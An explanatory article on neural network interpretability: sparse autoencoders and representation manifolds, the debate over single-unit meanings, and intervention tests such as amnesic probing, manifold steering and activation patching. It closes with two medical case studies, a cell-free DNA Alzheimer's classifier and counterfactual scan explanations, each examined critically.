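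The SAE still retains the curve, since its features can rebuild the embeddings. Bhalla and colleagues could recover some curves by grouping features according to when they were active. Features that belong to one curve tend to be active together, or to exclude each other, as those for cold and heat do. In a test on colours, days and temperatures, grouping by activity worked better than grouping features that point in similar directions. It also found a manifold that nobody had been looking for, which tracks how much measurement error a scientific text describes. Bhalla and colleagues still call such grouping unreliable and regard it as a workaround.

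Goodfire now proposes another method, the Block-Sparse Featurizer, which looks for manifolds from the start. Goodfire says this method recovers known shapes in artificial data far more faithfully than an SAE does. The company sells new tools, so it has a reason to stress the faults of the old ones, but Gurnee and colleagues, who work for a competitor in this research, describe much the same problem. They found ten features that covered the character-count curve, each active over its own range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. They call the extra pieces a "complexity tax" on the explanation. The features were still useful, because noticing them led the researchers to the curve.

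### Cammarata's case for single units

Nick Cammarata, another researcher at Goodfire, thinks that the field gave up on single units too early. He argues this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published on the company's website on 15 October 2026. Cammarata had helped to establish the view he now disputes. A 2020 paper that he wrote with Chris Olah and others presented one unit of InceptionV1, 4e:55, as a clear example of polysemanticity because both cats and cars activated it.

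According to the essay, 4e:55 detects a V shape, which appears in both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds that the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train also activate it, while round shapes inhibit it. Cammarata said he noticed this in about five seconds, after thousands of hours studying the model. On 30 October he revised the essay to clarify that the unit still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

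Cammarata's method is to look at the inputs that activate a unit and search for one description that covers them all. When he is stuck, he asks how he would describe the unit without listing groups of nouns, according to a passage of the essay that thezvi quotes in *I Can See Everything*. In one language model, he found a unit that responded mostly to "pr", but also to some apparently random strings and some Bengali text. When he decoded the strings and translated the Bengali, they turned out to be "pr" words as well.

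Cammarata thinks that most units that still look mixed developed through what he calls recursive generalisation. One unit first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would conclude that the unit mixes unrelated things.

Cammarata also used current AI tools to help him count the units he could interpret. GPT-2 XL, an early language model from OpenAI, has 307,200 units. The Hindustan Times reported that he judged about 70% of a random sample of 500 to have one main meaning. In 2023, when he worked at OpenAI, he could interpret only 1.7% of the model's units. For Qwen3-32B, a newer and larger model, he estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs, while 2–4% remain unexplained.

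A random sample of 500 units is large enough that chance would usually shift a figure of 70% by no more than about four percentage points. Deciding what counts as one meaning is harder, and thezvi warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable. The newer figure also counts poles, which treat a unit's positive and negative activations separately. A unit that responds to one thing when positive and to something unrelated when negative would count as two successes. If the poles succeed or fail independently, a 90% success rate for poles means that both poles are clear in only 81% of units.

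Someone who wants to split a unit's meaning can often do that too. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several AI agents to group the inputs that activate a unit by meaning. In one test on Llama 3.1 8B, it found about five groups per unit on average. That doesn't necessarily contradict Cammarata, because it might count cats, cars and pool tables as three meanings where he sees one V. A fairer test of any description would be to write it down first and then see how well it predicts the unit's activations on new inputs, including inputs that should leave the unit inactive.

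Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, made a similar objection. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that he found the work interesting but thought it defined a single meaning too loosely, and that several of the essay's examples still looked polysemantic to him. An OpenAI employee called the work potentially "a major moment in scientific history". Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and the counts for language models as preliminary. He has promised a technical paper. Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o 'pensamento' da IA* (2026) notes that the essay separates its observations from its proposed explanations and its speculation.

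Nanda's other objection, as the Hindustan Times reports it, is that understanding some of what a unit does can't guarantee a complete picture. This would hold even if every count were right. A unit for pointed objects could have a quite different role when a unit for socks is also active. A layer of 1,000 units has 499,500 possible pairs, and a list of labels for single units doesn't cover them.

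The units without labels are also a problem for the doctor. Suppose analysts can explain 970 of the 1,000 units that feed a readout. If each of the other 30 adds 0.05 to A's z, together they add 1.5, which is enough to raise A's score from the alarm's threshold of 0.5 to 0.82. The hospital could truthfully say that it understands 97% of the layer and still not know why the alarm went off.

Cammarata's essay and the research on manifolds may both be right. A unit that responds only to cold weather has one clear meaning, and it can also be part of a temperature scale. An analyst can interpret that unit correctly on its own but has to look at several units together to find the scale.

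### How far looking can go

What each of these maps shows depends on which layer is examined. In layer 2 of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gurnee and colleagues found a curve representing the number of characters already on the line. Near the end of the network, they studied the number of characters still available. An analyst who mapped only one of those layers would see only half of the calculation.

Maps also depend on what researchers look for. Before Gurnee and colleagues examined the model's features, they tried to understand the task with probes alone and made little progress. They later realised they had been training probes for quantities the model doesn't represent cleanly. Failing to find a property is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks it.

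A successful search shows that the layer contains the property in a form someone can read, at least for inputs like those tested, but not what the network does with it. Thomas Fel, a researcher on Bhalla's team, prefers to call networks glass boxes instead of black boxes. In Harvard's *'A beautiful puzzle'*, he says of their numbers and geometry, "We can see it, we just don't know what it means yet."

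If a map of the ward model showed patients along a smooth curve in order of breathing rate, with patient A near the high end, the doctor could conclude only that the mapped layer carries information about A's breathing.

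## Testing whether the network uses what the map shows

The ward model's third coordinate is the simplest case of information that can be read from an embedding but does not affect the output. Suppose again that it records which of two scanners took a patient's images. Patients A and C, both at 3, were scanned by the first, and B, at 9, by the second. A probe that predicts "second scanner" whenever the coordinate is above 6 is correct for all three. If an engineer then erases this information by setting the coordinate to 5 for everyone, no score changes.

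Erasing the direction the readout uses, (1, −1, 0), has a very different effect. The engineer erases it by replacing each patient's first two coordinates with the average of the two, which turns A's embedding into (1.5, 1.5, 3).

| Patient | Original score | Third coordinate erased | Readout's direction erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| C | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.62 |

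Every patient now has the same score, and the alarm goes off for C as well.

Here we could tell from the readout's formula what it uses, without running a test. In a real network, several layers may lie between the map and the output, and researchers can rarely tell from the weights what those layers use. They have to change the activations and see how the output changes.

### Erasing a property

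Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, a language model from Google that predicts words from their context. Probes could already read a word's part of speech from BERT's embeddings, for example, but nobody knew whether BERT used it to predict the word. The test has four steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the embeddings.
2. Remove from every embedding the directions that the probe relies on.
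3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until the probes do no better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the altered embeddings to the last step of the network and compare its word predictions with the original ones.

Removing many directions would damage any network, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. BERT's accuracy before any removal was about 94%. The table gives four of the six properties they studied.

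| Property erased | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy afterwards | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (broad classes) | 92% | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 94% | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Grammatical role | 76% | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 36 | 94% | 94% |

A probe could find the start of a phrase quite reliably, but erasing that information did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from erasing them, though six is a small sample.

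The part-of-speech result is the most convincing. Grammatical role seems to matter even more, but erasing it removed 738 of the 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random did nearly as much damage.

The phrase result is also limited because Elazar and colleagues erased the information at the end of the network, and earlier layers may already have used it. In that test, BERT could also see the word it was predicting. When they hid the word, as in BERT's original training, erasing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, while erasing random directions lowered it by less than half a point. So a property can be useless for one kind of input and slightly useful for another, even at the same layer.

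If removing a property changes nothing, that doesn't prove the network ignores it, either. The method erases only what a linear probe can find. Researchers have also found parts of some language models that are normally inactive but take over when another part stops working.

### Moving an activation along a curve

Erasing a property is a blunt test. If a map shows patients along a curve in order of breathing rate, the hospital can instead move patient A along that curve and see whether the score follows:

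1. Run many patients' records through the network and average the embeddings of patients with the same breathing rate.
2. Fit a smooth curve through the averages.
3. Find A's place on the curve, say at 30 breaths a minute, and move A's embedding to the point for 16. Leave alone any part of the embedding that the curve doesn't cover.
4. Let the rest of the network finish its calculation.
5. Compare the new score with 0.82, then repeat for other points on the curve and other patients.

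If the score fell steadily as A moved towards 16, that would be evidence that the model uses this curve for A. If the score stayed at 0.82, the curve would be no more relevant to the flag than the scanner is.

Goodfire describes an experiment of this kind on a small network that learned to predict the next picture in Mountain Car, a simple simulation of a car in a valley. The network receives a picture and an action (accelerate left, accelerate right or do nothing). *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) gives the details. The first part of the network turns each picture into 64 activations. The researchers collected these from 100 runs, grouped them by the car's position, averaged each group and fitted a curve through the averages.

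The curve bends round until its ends nearly meet, so pictures of the car at the far left and pictures of it near the goal on the right have similar embeddings.

The researchers then moved an activation in 20 steps from a position left of centre to one on the right-hand hill. When they followed the curve, the predicted pictures showed the car moving smoothly up the hill. When they took a straight line between the same two points, the car became blurred or had no clear position, then jumped to its destination. Goodfire adds that some straight lines cross another part of the curve, and the car then appears at the position for that part.

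This is good evidence that the network uses the curve to draw the car, because the drawing followed each change. The case was also about as easy as one could design, since the researchers knew the car's exact position in every picture. A probe could also recover the car's velocity fairly accurately from the same activations, but the experiment changed only its position, so it doesn't show whether the network uses what it stores about velocity.

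Wurgaft and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between distances along this curve and distances between the network's outputs. This adds very little, because the "outputs" were probabilities that the researchers had computed from the same activations, not the predicted pictures.

### Steering a language model

In the May 2026 paper's main experiments, Wurgaft and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B, the language model with the loop of weekdays, questions such as what day comes four days after Monday. They asked similar questions about months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages, and fitted two curves for each topic.

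The activation manifold is a curve that describes activity inside the model. To build it, the researchers took the embedding of the last token for each question at layer 28, near the end of the network, and used PCA to reduce it to 64 dimensions. They then averaged the embeddings for all questions with the same correct answer and ran a smooth curve through the averages. For weekdays and months, they closed the curve into a loop.

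The behaviour manifold describes what comes out. For the weekday questions, the model's output is a probability for each day plus one for everything else. They averaged these probabilities by correct answer and fitted a second curve. To measure how far apart two sets of probabilities p and q are, they used the Hellinger distance:

d(p,q) = √[Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²] / √2

The distance is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if no outcome has a probability above 0 in both. In the ward example, A's probabilities of declining and not declining are 0.82 and 0.18, and C's are 0.38 and 0.62. The square roots differ by 0.29 and 0.36, so the distance between A's output and C's is 0.33. A and B have the same output, so the distance between their outputs is 0, however far apart their embeddings are.

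If the model's output depends on position along the activation curve, distances along the two curves should rise and fall together. They did, and the match was much closer than when distance between the activations was measured in a straight line.

| Subject | Correlation with output distance, along the curve | Same, straight line | Deviation from normal outputs, steering along the curve | Same, straight line |
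|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The correlations involve no intervention, so on their own they are no better evidence than a probe. The last two columns come from steering, or changing activations to push the output towards a chosen result. The researchers picked two answers, replaced the model's activation with each of 50 points on a path between them and added up how far the resulting outputs strayed from the behaviour curve. The outputs strayed 2.8 times less on average when the path followed the activation curve than when it was straight. Along the activation curve from Monday to Thursday, the model's answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday. On a straight path, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes words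 that weren't days became more likely than any single day.

Geometry helps to explain the jumps. Suppose the seven days sit evenly around a circle of radius 1. The midpoint of the curve from Monday to Thursday lies between Tuesday and Wednesday, but the midpoint of the straight line is only 0.22 from the centre and between 0.8 and 1.2 from every day. Ordinary questions don't produce activations there, so training didn't prepare the later layers to handle such activations.

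Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They chose a path along the behaviour curve and used software to search for activations that would produce those outputs, starting from a straight line. The search bent the line towards the activation curve. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the resulting paths scored 0.47 to 0.78, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for straight lines. The match is far from complete, but it is the most persuasive result in the paper because the search was set up only to match the outputs.

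The steering comparison is flawed because the two methods changed different amounts of each question's activation. The curve method changed only the 64 dimensions that PCA had kept, while the straight-line method overwrote the whole activation. Some of the garbling may therefore come from losing what the other dimensions stored about the question, rather than from leaving the curve.

These experiments also changed the model's answer directly, at a late layer, rather than an intermediate quantity used to reach it. Moving an activation around the loop of months changes which month the model names, but it doesn't show how the model did the sum. Earlier research found that the sum relies on the model's circles for ordinary numbers instead. Wurgaft and colleagues list intermediate quantities as future work, along with concepts whose order nobody knows in advance. In a ward model, breathing rate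 would be an intermediate quantity, since the output is a risk score.

### What the biggest patterns leave out

Researchers often choose what to change in a network by looking at a picture of the largest patterns in its activations. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested whether a pattern's size indicates its importance. One of their networks received 32 inputs, each 0 or 1, and had to give two yes-or-no answers. The easy answer copied one of the inputs, and the hard answer was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. After training, the network got both right on every new example.

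The two answers are equally important to what the network does. But *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the layer just before the output, the easy one accounted for over half of the variance and the hard one for only about 5%. A plot of the first two principal components showed two clusters, split by the easy answer, with no visible sign of the hard one. When the researchers kept only those two components, the network still got every easy answer right but did no better than guessing on the hard ones. Its hard answers didn't improve until the researchers kept at least four components. t-SNE did somewhat better, but the hard answer became difficult to find there too once the network had several easy ones to learn.

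By changing the network's embeddings, Lampinen and colleagues found information that was not visible in the plots. For each answer, they calculated the difference between the typical embeddings for "yes" and "no", then added or subtracted multiples of it. They could flip either answer on every test example without affecting the other, unless the change was extremely large. The hard answer needed a smaller change. Someone with only the PCA plot, however, would not have known to look for it, as they did.

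This happens partly because networks learn easy things first. Training on the hard answer first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Features present in 10% of examples also took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in half. A ward model might therefore detect a rare complication reliably even if the complication takes up too little variance to show up on a map. But the bias isn't universal. In one experiment with a common type of image network, an object's shape took up more variance than its colour, although colour was easier to learn.

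Sparse autoencoders may have the same blind spot, because training rewards them for rebuilding the parts of an embedding that vary most.

What a simplified picture leaves out can also go unnoticed until the data change. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small language models on sequences of nested brackets to predict which type of bracket should close next. An attention head in the second layer finds the matching opening bracket by comparing vectors. The researchers reduced those vectors to as few as four dimensions, put them back and ran the rest of the network.

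The reduced network made the same prediction as the original nearly every time on familiar arrangements of brackets, but much less often on new ones, where the original was still almost always right. The reduction kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but lost finer detail that the original needed for unfamiliar arrangements.

Another simplification made the head use only its single best match. This version did slightly better than the original on brackets nested more deeply than any in training, so an engineer who studied it would have overestimated how well the real network handles them.

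Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in models trained on Java code. Simplified versions matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. All these models were small, and the gaps may be a different size in a hospital's model. But a hospital that checks a simplified account of its model only on last year's patients could easily miss such a gap.

### An intervention that works for the wrong reason

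An intervention can change the output exactly as predicted without having found what the network normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a tiny network that returns whatever number x it receives. It has three hidden units:

| Unit | Activation | Weight in the output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | x | 1 |

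Only unit 3 passes information about the input to the output. Unit 1 varies with the input but does not affect the output, and unit 2 could affect the output but is always 0.

The intervention is activation patching, which copies part of the activations from one input into another. An input of 5 produces the embedding (5, 0, 5), and an input of 1 produces (1, 0, 1). Suppose a researcher patches the first embedding into the second, but only along (0.71, 0.71, 0), the direction halfway between units 1 and 2. The embeddings differ by 2.83 along this direction, so the patch adds 2.83 × (0.71, 0.71, 0), or (2, 2, 0), to the second embedding. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

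Patching this direction turned a 1 into a 5, but it did so by using the variation in unit 1, which normally has no effect, to switch on unit 2, which is normally inactive. The result therefore doesn't show that the network uses this direction to carry the input.

Makelov and colleagues report the same effect in GPT-2 Small, a smaller version of GPT-2 XL. They gave the model sentences in which two people go somewhere and one hands something over, so the model should name the other as the recipient. They then searched one layer for a direction that would make the model switch names. Patching along that direction removed 47% of the model's preference for the right name, but replacing the layer's entire activation, which includes that direction, didn't reduce it at all.

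They propose splitting the direction into a part that cannot affect anything later in the network and a remainder, then patching along the remainder alone. For the suspicious direction, this reduced the effect from 47% to 13.5%. A direction from elsewhere in the network passed the check, with an effect of 141% before and 128% after. An effect above 100% means that, on average, the patched model scores the wrong name above the right one.

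In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend the search method, which some of them had developed. They point out that the suspicious direction changed the model's actual answer in only about 4% of cases, a result they would count as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this and argued that several parts of a network often contribute to one answer, so a part that shifts the model's preference halfway still matters. Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, on factual knowledge, for fitting each direction to a single pair of facts and testing it on the same pair, which seems a fair criticism.

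Their main technical objection is that the check can reject a genuine direction. In the tiny network, unit 3 is the direction (0, 0, 1), and the split leaves a remainder of (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along that remainder gives 1.8 instead of 5, so unit 3 appears to fail. But the result depends on the remainder's length. The original paper's patching formula uses directions of length 1, and stretching the remainder to that length brings the output back to 5. Stretching the misleading direction's remainder to length 1 also brings the output back to 5, so we can't tell from a network this small whether the check works.

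Wu and colleagues also reject the word "illusion", because the direction's effect is a real property of the network. That effect may be enough for someone who wants to control a model. But the doctor wants to know why the alarm went off last night, and a pathway that was inactive then can't be the reason.

### What a successful intervention leaves open

Even if moving patient A along the breathing-rate curve lowers the score below 0.5, and the result passes the check for silent pathways, the hospital can't assume that the same curve matters for other kinds of patient. When Friedman and colleagues' bracket networks processed new arrangements, they relied on details that hardly mattered for familiar ones. Testing adults after surgery might reveal little about children or about patients from a hospital with different equipment.

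The hospital also can't conclude that breathing rate is the whole explanation. Lampinen and colleagues warn that researchers usually pick targets with methods such as PCA and clustering, so a small but important feature may never get tested. A strong intervention can also hide the effects of other features. If an engineer raises the first coordinate of A's embedding by 10, the score goes above 0.999 and stays there even if the second coordinate rises by 3. The engineer might wrongly decide that the second coordinate is irrelevant, although raising it by 3 on its own would have cut A's score from 0.82 to 0.18.

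Lampinen and colleagues advise starting from the outputs, listing everything they depend on, and then looking for each item inside the network. This is manageable for a network with two yes-or-no answers, but they concede that it may not be for systems with much richer inputs and outputs.

Two descriptions of the same computation can both pass every test. For example, the ward model's readout can be described as comparing two quantities, the first and second coordinates, or as measuring one quantity, the difference between them. Both descriptions predict the same score after any change to the embedding, so no intervention can distinguish them. Wu and colleagues make a similar point about the tiny network. Makelov and colleagues accept that rotating that network's axes would turn the misleading direction into the genuine one, but they argue that this is much less plausible in GPT-2, where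 the rotation would have to mix activations from different parts of the model.

The problem gets worse as descriptions become more flexible. Wurgaft and colleagues cite work by Sutter and others showing that if researchers allow arbitrarily complex descriptions, they can get a match that explains nothing. Wurgaft and colleagues propose accepting only descriptions that follow curves fitted to activations from ordinary inputs. This would exclude many contrived accounts, but the two engineers still wouldn't know which of them is right.

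## Two medical models studied through their geometry

Methods that work on small, orderly tasks, such as those involving months or brackets, may not carry over to medicine, because patients vary in less regular ways. Two projects published in 2026 tried them on medical models. One examined a network that detects Alzheimer's disease from DNA in the blood. The other generates altered versions of a patient's scan to show what would change the diagnosis. The four questions from the opening section apply to both: is the map accurate, does the network use what the map shows, does the map explain this patient's score, and does it help the doctor?

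### Fragments of DNA in the blood

Dying cells release short pieces of DNA, called cell-free DNA, into the bloodstream. Inside a cell, DNA winds around protein spools called nucleosomes, and enzymes tend to cut it between the spools. About 147 letters of DNA fit around one spool, and a typical fragment is about 167 letters long because it includes a short linker beside the spool. Some letters carry methyl groups, chemical tags that affect which genes are active. The pattern of these tags, called methylation, differs between types of cell, so it can help show which cells have been dying.

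*Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* (2025) introduced Pleiades, a family of networks that the company Prima Mente trained on 1.9 trillion tokens of human DNA. Each token is either a letter or a methyl group. The largest network has 7 billion parameters, the numbers that a network adjusts during training.

Prima Mente built a test for Alzheimer's using blood from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had been diagnosed with the disease. The patients and controls were similar in age and sex. Their samples contained over 30 billion DNA fragments. Prima Mente kept those from regions of the genome where methylation differs between the relevant cell types, and Pleiades gave each fragment an embedding. Another network combined each person's fragment embeddings into one per region, then combined those into a single embedding for the person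 and produced a diagnosis.

### Nine features that follow length

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, from January 2026, describes how the company looked for the basis of these diagnoses. Goodfire began with probes on Pleiades's last layer, which read a fragment's length and methylation accurately but were less accurate about where in the genome it came from. The probes alone couldn't show which property the diagnosis depended on, because a model can store information it hardly uses, as BERT did with phrase boundaries.

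Goodfire therefore trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and applied gradient attribution, which estimates a feature's contribution from how steeply the output changes when the feature changes slightly. In the ward model, the slopes of z for the three coordinates are 1, −1 and 0. Multiplying these by A's activations gives contributions of 2, −1 and 0, which are exact because the readout is a simple sum. In a network with several layers, the slopes change with the activations, so the contributions are approximate.

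Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. Goodfire's researchers had expected methylation to dominate.

This is better evidence than a probe gives that the model uses these features, because attribution follows the calculation through to the diagnosis. But features that track fragment length may also carry other information. Some of the nine could partly reflect methylation, because fragments with little methylation are generally shorter than heavily methylated ones (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond*). Goodfire does not report erasing the length features, or setting them to a typical value, to see whether the diagnoses changed.

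Goodfire then plotted the fragments' embeddings on their first three principal components, and the fragments lay in order of length along a U-shaped curve. The researchers measured how sharply the curve bends at each length and picked out 147 and 167 letters, the two nucleosome lengths, as lengths the network may represent more precisely.

That conclusion is shaky. The write-up describes 167 as a point of minimum curvature in one passage and as a curvature peak in another. Projecting a curve onto a few dimensions can also alter its bends. The rim of a coin curves equally everywhere, but seen at an angle it looks like an ellipse, which bends most sharply at its two ends. Even if the bends are real, they may have nothing to do with Alzheimer's. Liu and colleagues report that the most common fragment length in blood is 166 letters, so representing lengths around there precisely would likely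 help a network that learns to predict fragments.

### A test on 25 people

Goodfire then built a much simpler classifier from fragment lengths alone, without Pleiades. The researchers calculated seven measures, such as the median length and the share of fragments shorter than the nucleosome core, in each of 354 regions. This gave 2,478 candidate features for 81 people, so some patterns could appear by chance. To reduce that risk, they resampled the 81 people at random 100 times and kept only the eleven features that their selection procedure chose at least 90 times. The final classifier combines these features with weights, like the ward model's readout.

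They tested it on 25 people from another cohort, called OPTIMA, which differed mainly in age, in how doctors had made the diagnosis and possibly in how laboratories had handled the samples. They report the results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that the classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with the disease than to a randomly chosen person without it. If three patients score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two controls score 0.6 and 0.2, the patient has the higher score in five of the six possible patient-control pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average. AUROC only measures ranking, so it doesn't show whether a score of 0.8 means an 80% risk, or how many healthy people would get a false alarm.

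| Measures used | AUROC in the 25 people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated cell type of origin | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| Length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67–0.99 |
| Length and cell type | 0.83 | 0.65–0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The interval for fragment length runs from little better than guessing to almost perfect. If 12 of the 25 people had Alzheimer's, moving one of those 12 from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUROC by 0.08, which is more than the 0.06 gained by adding methylation to fragment length.

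It is also too early to say that length works better than methylation, because their intervals overlap between 0.56 and 0.79. There can be a real difference even when intervals overlap, but 25 people are too few to be confident of one. Other groups have had much more success with methylation. *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Alzheimer’s Disease Genetic Research*, a 2025 review, describes a study that used methylation to look for DNA from brain cells and correctly identified everyone with Alzheimer's. Goodfire's methylation measures were simple summaries, such as the average rate in a region, and may have missed what that study found.

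Goodfire also tried its final classifier on people with Parkinson's disease, where the AUROC was 0.51 (95% interval 0.41–0.62). The researchers take this as a sign that the classifier may be specific to Alzheimer's. But the result would be the same if the Parkinson's samples came from a laboratory whose methods interfered with the classifier. In *Cell-free DNA fragmentomes for noninvasive detection of liver cirrhosis and other diseases*, Annapragada, Foda and colleagues (2026) studied 1,576 people and found altered fragment patterns in a wide range of illnesses. Their classifier for liver disease responded only slightly to other conditions, so a specific test seems possible. To show that Goodfire's classifier is specific to Alzheimer's, researchers would have to test it on many more diseases than Parkinson's.

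### Illness or sample handling

Goodfire warns that fragment length might predict the diagnosis because of a confounder, meaning something other than the disease that differs between patients and controls. Meals could be one, since Liu and colleagues report that the share of short fragments rises within 30 minutes of eating and that the trend has reversed after two hours. The type of collection tube and the delay before processing are also possible confounders. In 219 clinical samples, *Evaluation of pre-analytical factors affecting plasma DNA analysis* found shorter fragments in plasma processed immediately than in archived plasma. *Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease* found that fragment sizes change with age, though the age matching in the main cohort should have limited that problem.

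As a sensible precaution, Goodfire replaced each measure with its rank among the same person's regions. If three regions have average lengths of 160, 165 and 170 letters, and poor storage adds 5 to each, the ranks don't change. They could still change if handling affects some regions more than others. In one common type of tube, a delay in processing increases the amount of DNA from white blood cells, and Goodfire included several regions to represent immune cells.

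The test on OPTIMA also offers some protection, because a quirk of sample handling in the first study would have to recur in the second. That could happen, for example, if both studies drew patients' blood at a clinic in the afternoon and volunteers' blood in the morning before breakfast.

### What Pleiades contributed

The test on the 25 people provides nearly all the evidence about Alzheimer's disease, and it didn't involve Pleiades, so anyone with the blood samples could have run it. Cancer researchers had already linked truncated fragments to disease, which is partly why Goodfire chose its measures. Inspecting the network gave the researchers a reason to try length before many other possibilities, a use that Goodfire calls "hypothesis triage". The map contributed least, because although it helped the researchers choose which ranges of length to count, those ranges match nucleosome sizes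 that biologists already knew.

The simple classifier doesn't prove that Pleiades relies on length, either. Decoding Bio's newsletter *BioByte 146* reports an AUROC of 0.82 for the full Pleiades classifier, close to the figures for the simple ones, but two classifiers can have the same AUROC and still disagree about which people are ill. Comparing their scores person by person would be more informative, as would changing the fragment lengths that Pleiades receives and checking whether its diagnoses change.

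The finding is less new than Goodfire suggests. Liu and colleagues' review describes an earlier exploratory study in which people with Alzheimer's had about as much cell-free DNA as healthy older people, but significantly less of it at the peaks around 166 and 500 letters. *Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer's Disease* compared 35 patients with 35 controls and found no significant difference in median fragment length (167 and 165 letters, respectively). This doesn't contradict Goodfire's result, since a difference in a few regions could disappear in the overall median. But a doctor couldn't expect to spot Alzheimer's from a patient's average fragment length alone.

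Goodfire said it was validating the finding in larger cohorts, but no results seem to have been published. A 2026 conference paper on Pleiades, *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model*, does not mention Alzheimer's in its abstract. GEN, a biotechnology trade magazine, reports that Pleiades is part of a clinical study at 15 sites in the UK. It also reports an 89% success rate for detecting early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, rising to 97% when combined with protein markers. Those figures measure the performance of the whole model, so they can't confirm that fragment length is what matters.

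Suppose patient A took this blood test and got a positive result. No single dot on Goodfire's map would represent A, because each dot is one fragment and A's sample contains millions. Knowing that Pleiades generally relies on length wouldn't tell the doctor which of those fragments led to the result. The 11-feature classifier's score would be easier to explain, since each feature contributes its value times its weight, but a different classifier produced A's result. Goodfire didn't test whether any of this helps doctors, as that wasn't the aim of its work.

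### Splitting a scan into two codes

Class-association manifold learning is much closer to what the doctor wants, because it produces a comparison for one patient. Cai Yunpeng's team at the Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology (SIAT) presented it in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* as *Bridging the interpretability gap for medical artificial intelligence models* (2026). Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate Explanation Model for Image Classifiers using Class Association Embedding*, had set out an earlier version in detail:

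1. An encoder network turns each image into two codes. The class code has only eight numbers and is supposed to hold whatever distinguishes the diagnoses. The individual code has about a million numbers and holds everything else, such as the shape of the patient's skull.
2. A decoder network rebuilds the image from its two codes.
3. During training, software picks two images with different diagnoses, such as a brain scan with a tumour and one without, and swaps their class codes. The decoder then draws two new images. Ideally, one shows the first patient's brain without the tumour, and the other shows the second patient's brain with one.
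4. Another network, the discriminator, judges whether each new image looks real and which diagnosis it shows. Training penalises the encoder and decoder if the image looks fake or shows the wrong diagnosis.
5. The encoder processes the new images, the software swaps the class codes back, and the decoder tries to recover the originals.

Swapping separates the codes. If the first patient's individual code still contains some information about the tumour, the decoder combines it with a class code for a normal brain after the swap, and the discriminator will often reject the result. Over many pairs, this pushes signs of disease out of the individual code. Rebuilding the original scan still requires them, so they end up in the class code, which has only eight numbers and therefore little room for anything irrelevant.

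To explain a diagnosis, the software encodes the patient's scan as a class code c₁ and an individual code s₁. It then takes a class code c₂ from an image with a different diagnosis and moves from one to the other in a straight line:

c = (1 − t)c₁ + tc₂, with t rising from 0 to 1

At each step, the decoder combines c with the patient's s₁ to draw a new image. The process can stop once the classifier's output changes. The doctor would see the lesion gradually fade from the patient's scan, and could subtract the last image from the first to highlight what changed. The final image is a counterfactual, an altered version of the input that shows what would have changed the output. It also depends on which healthy scan supplies c₂, since a different one may give a different contrast.

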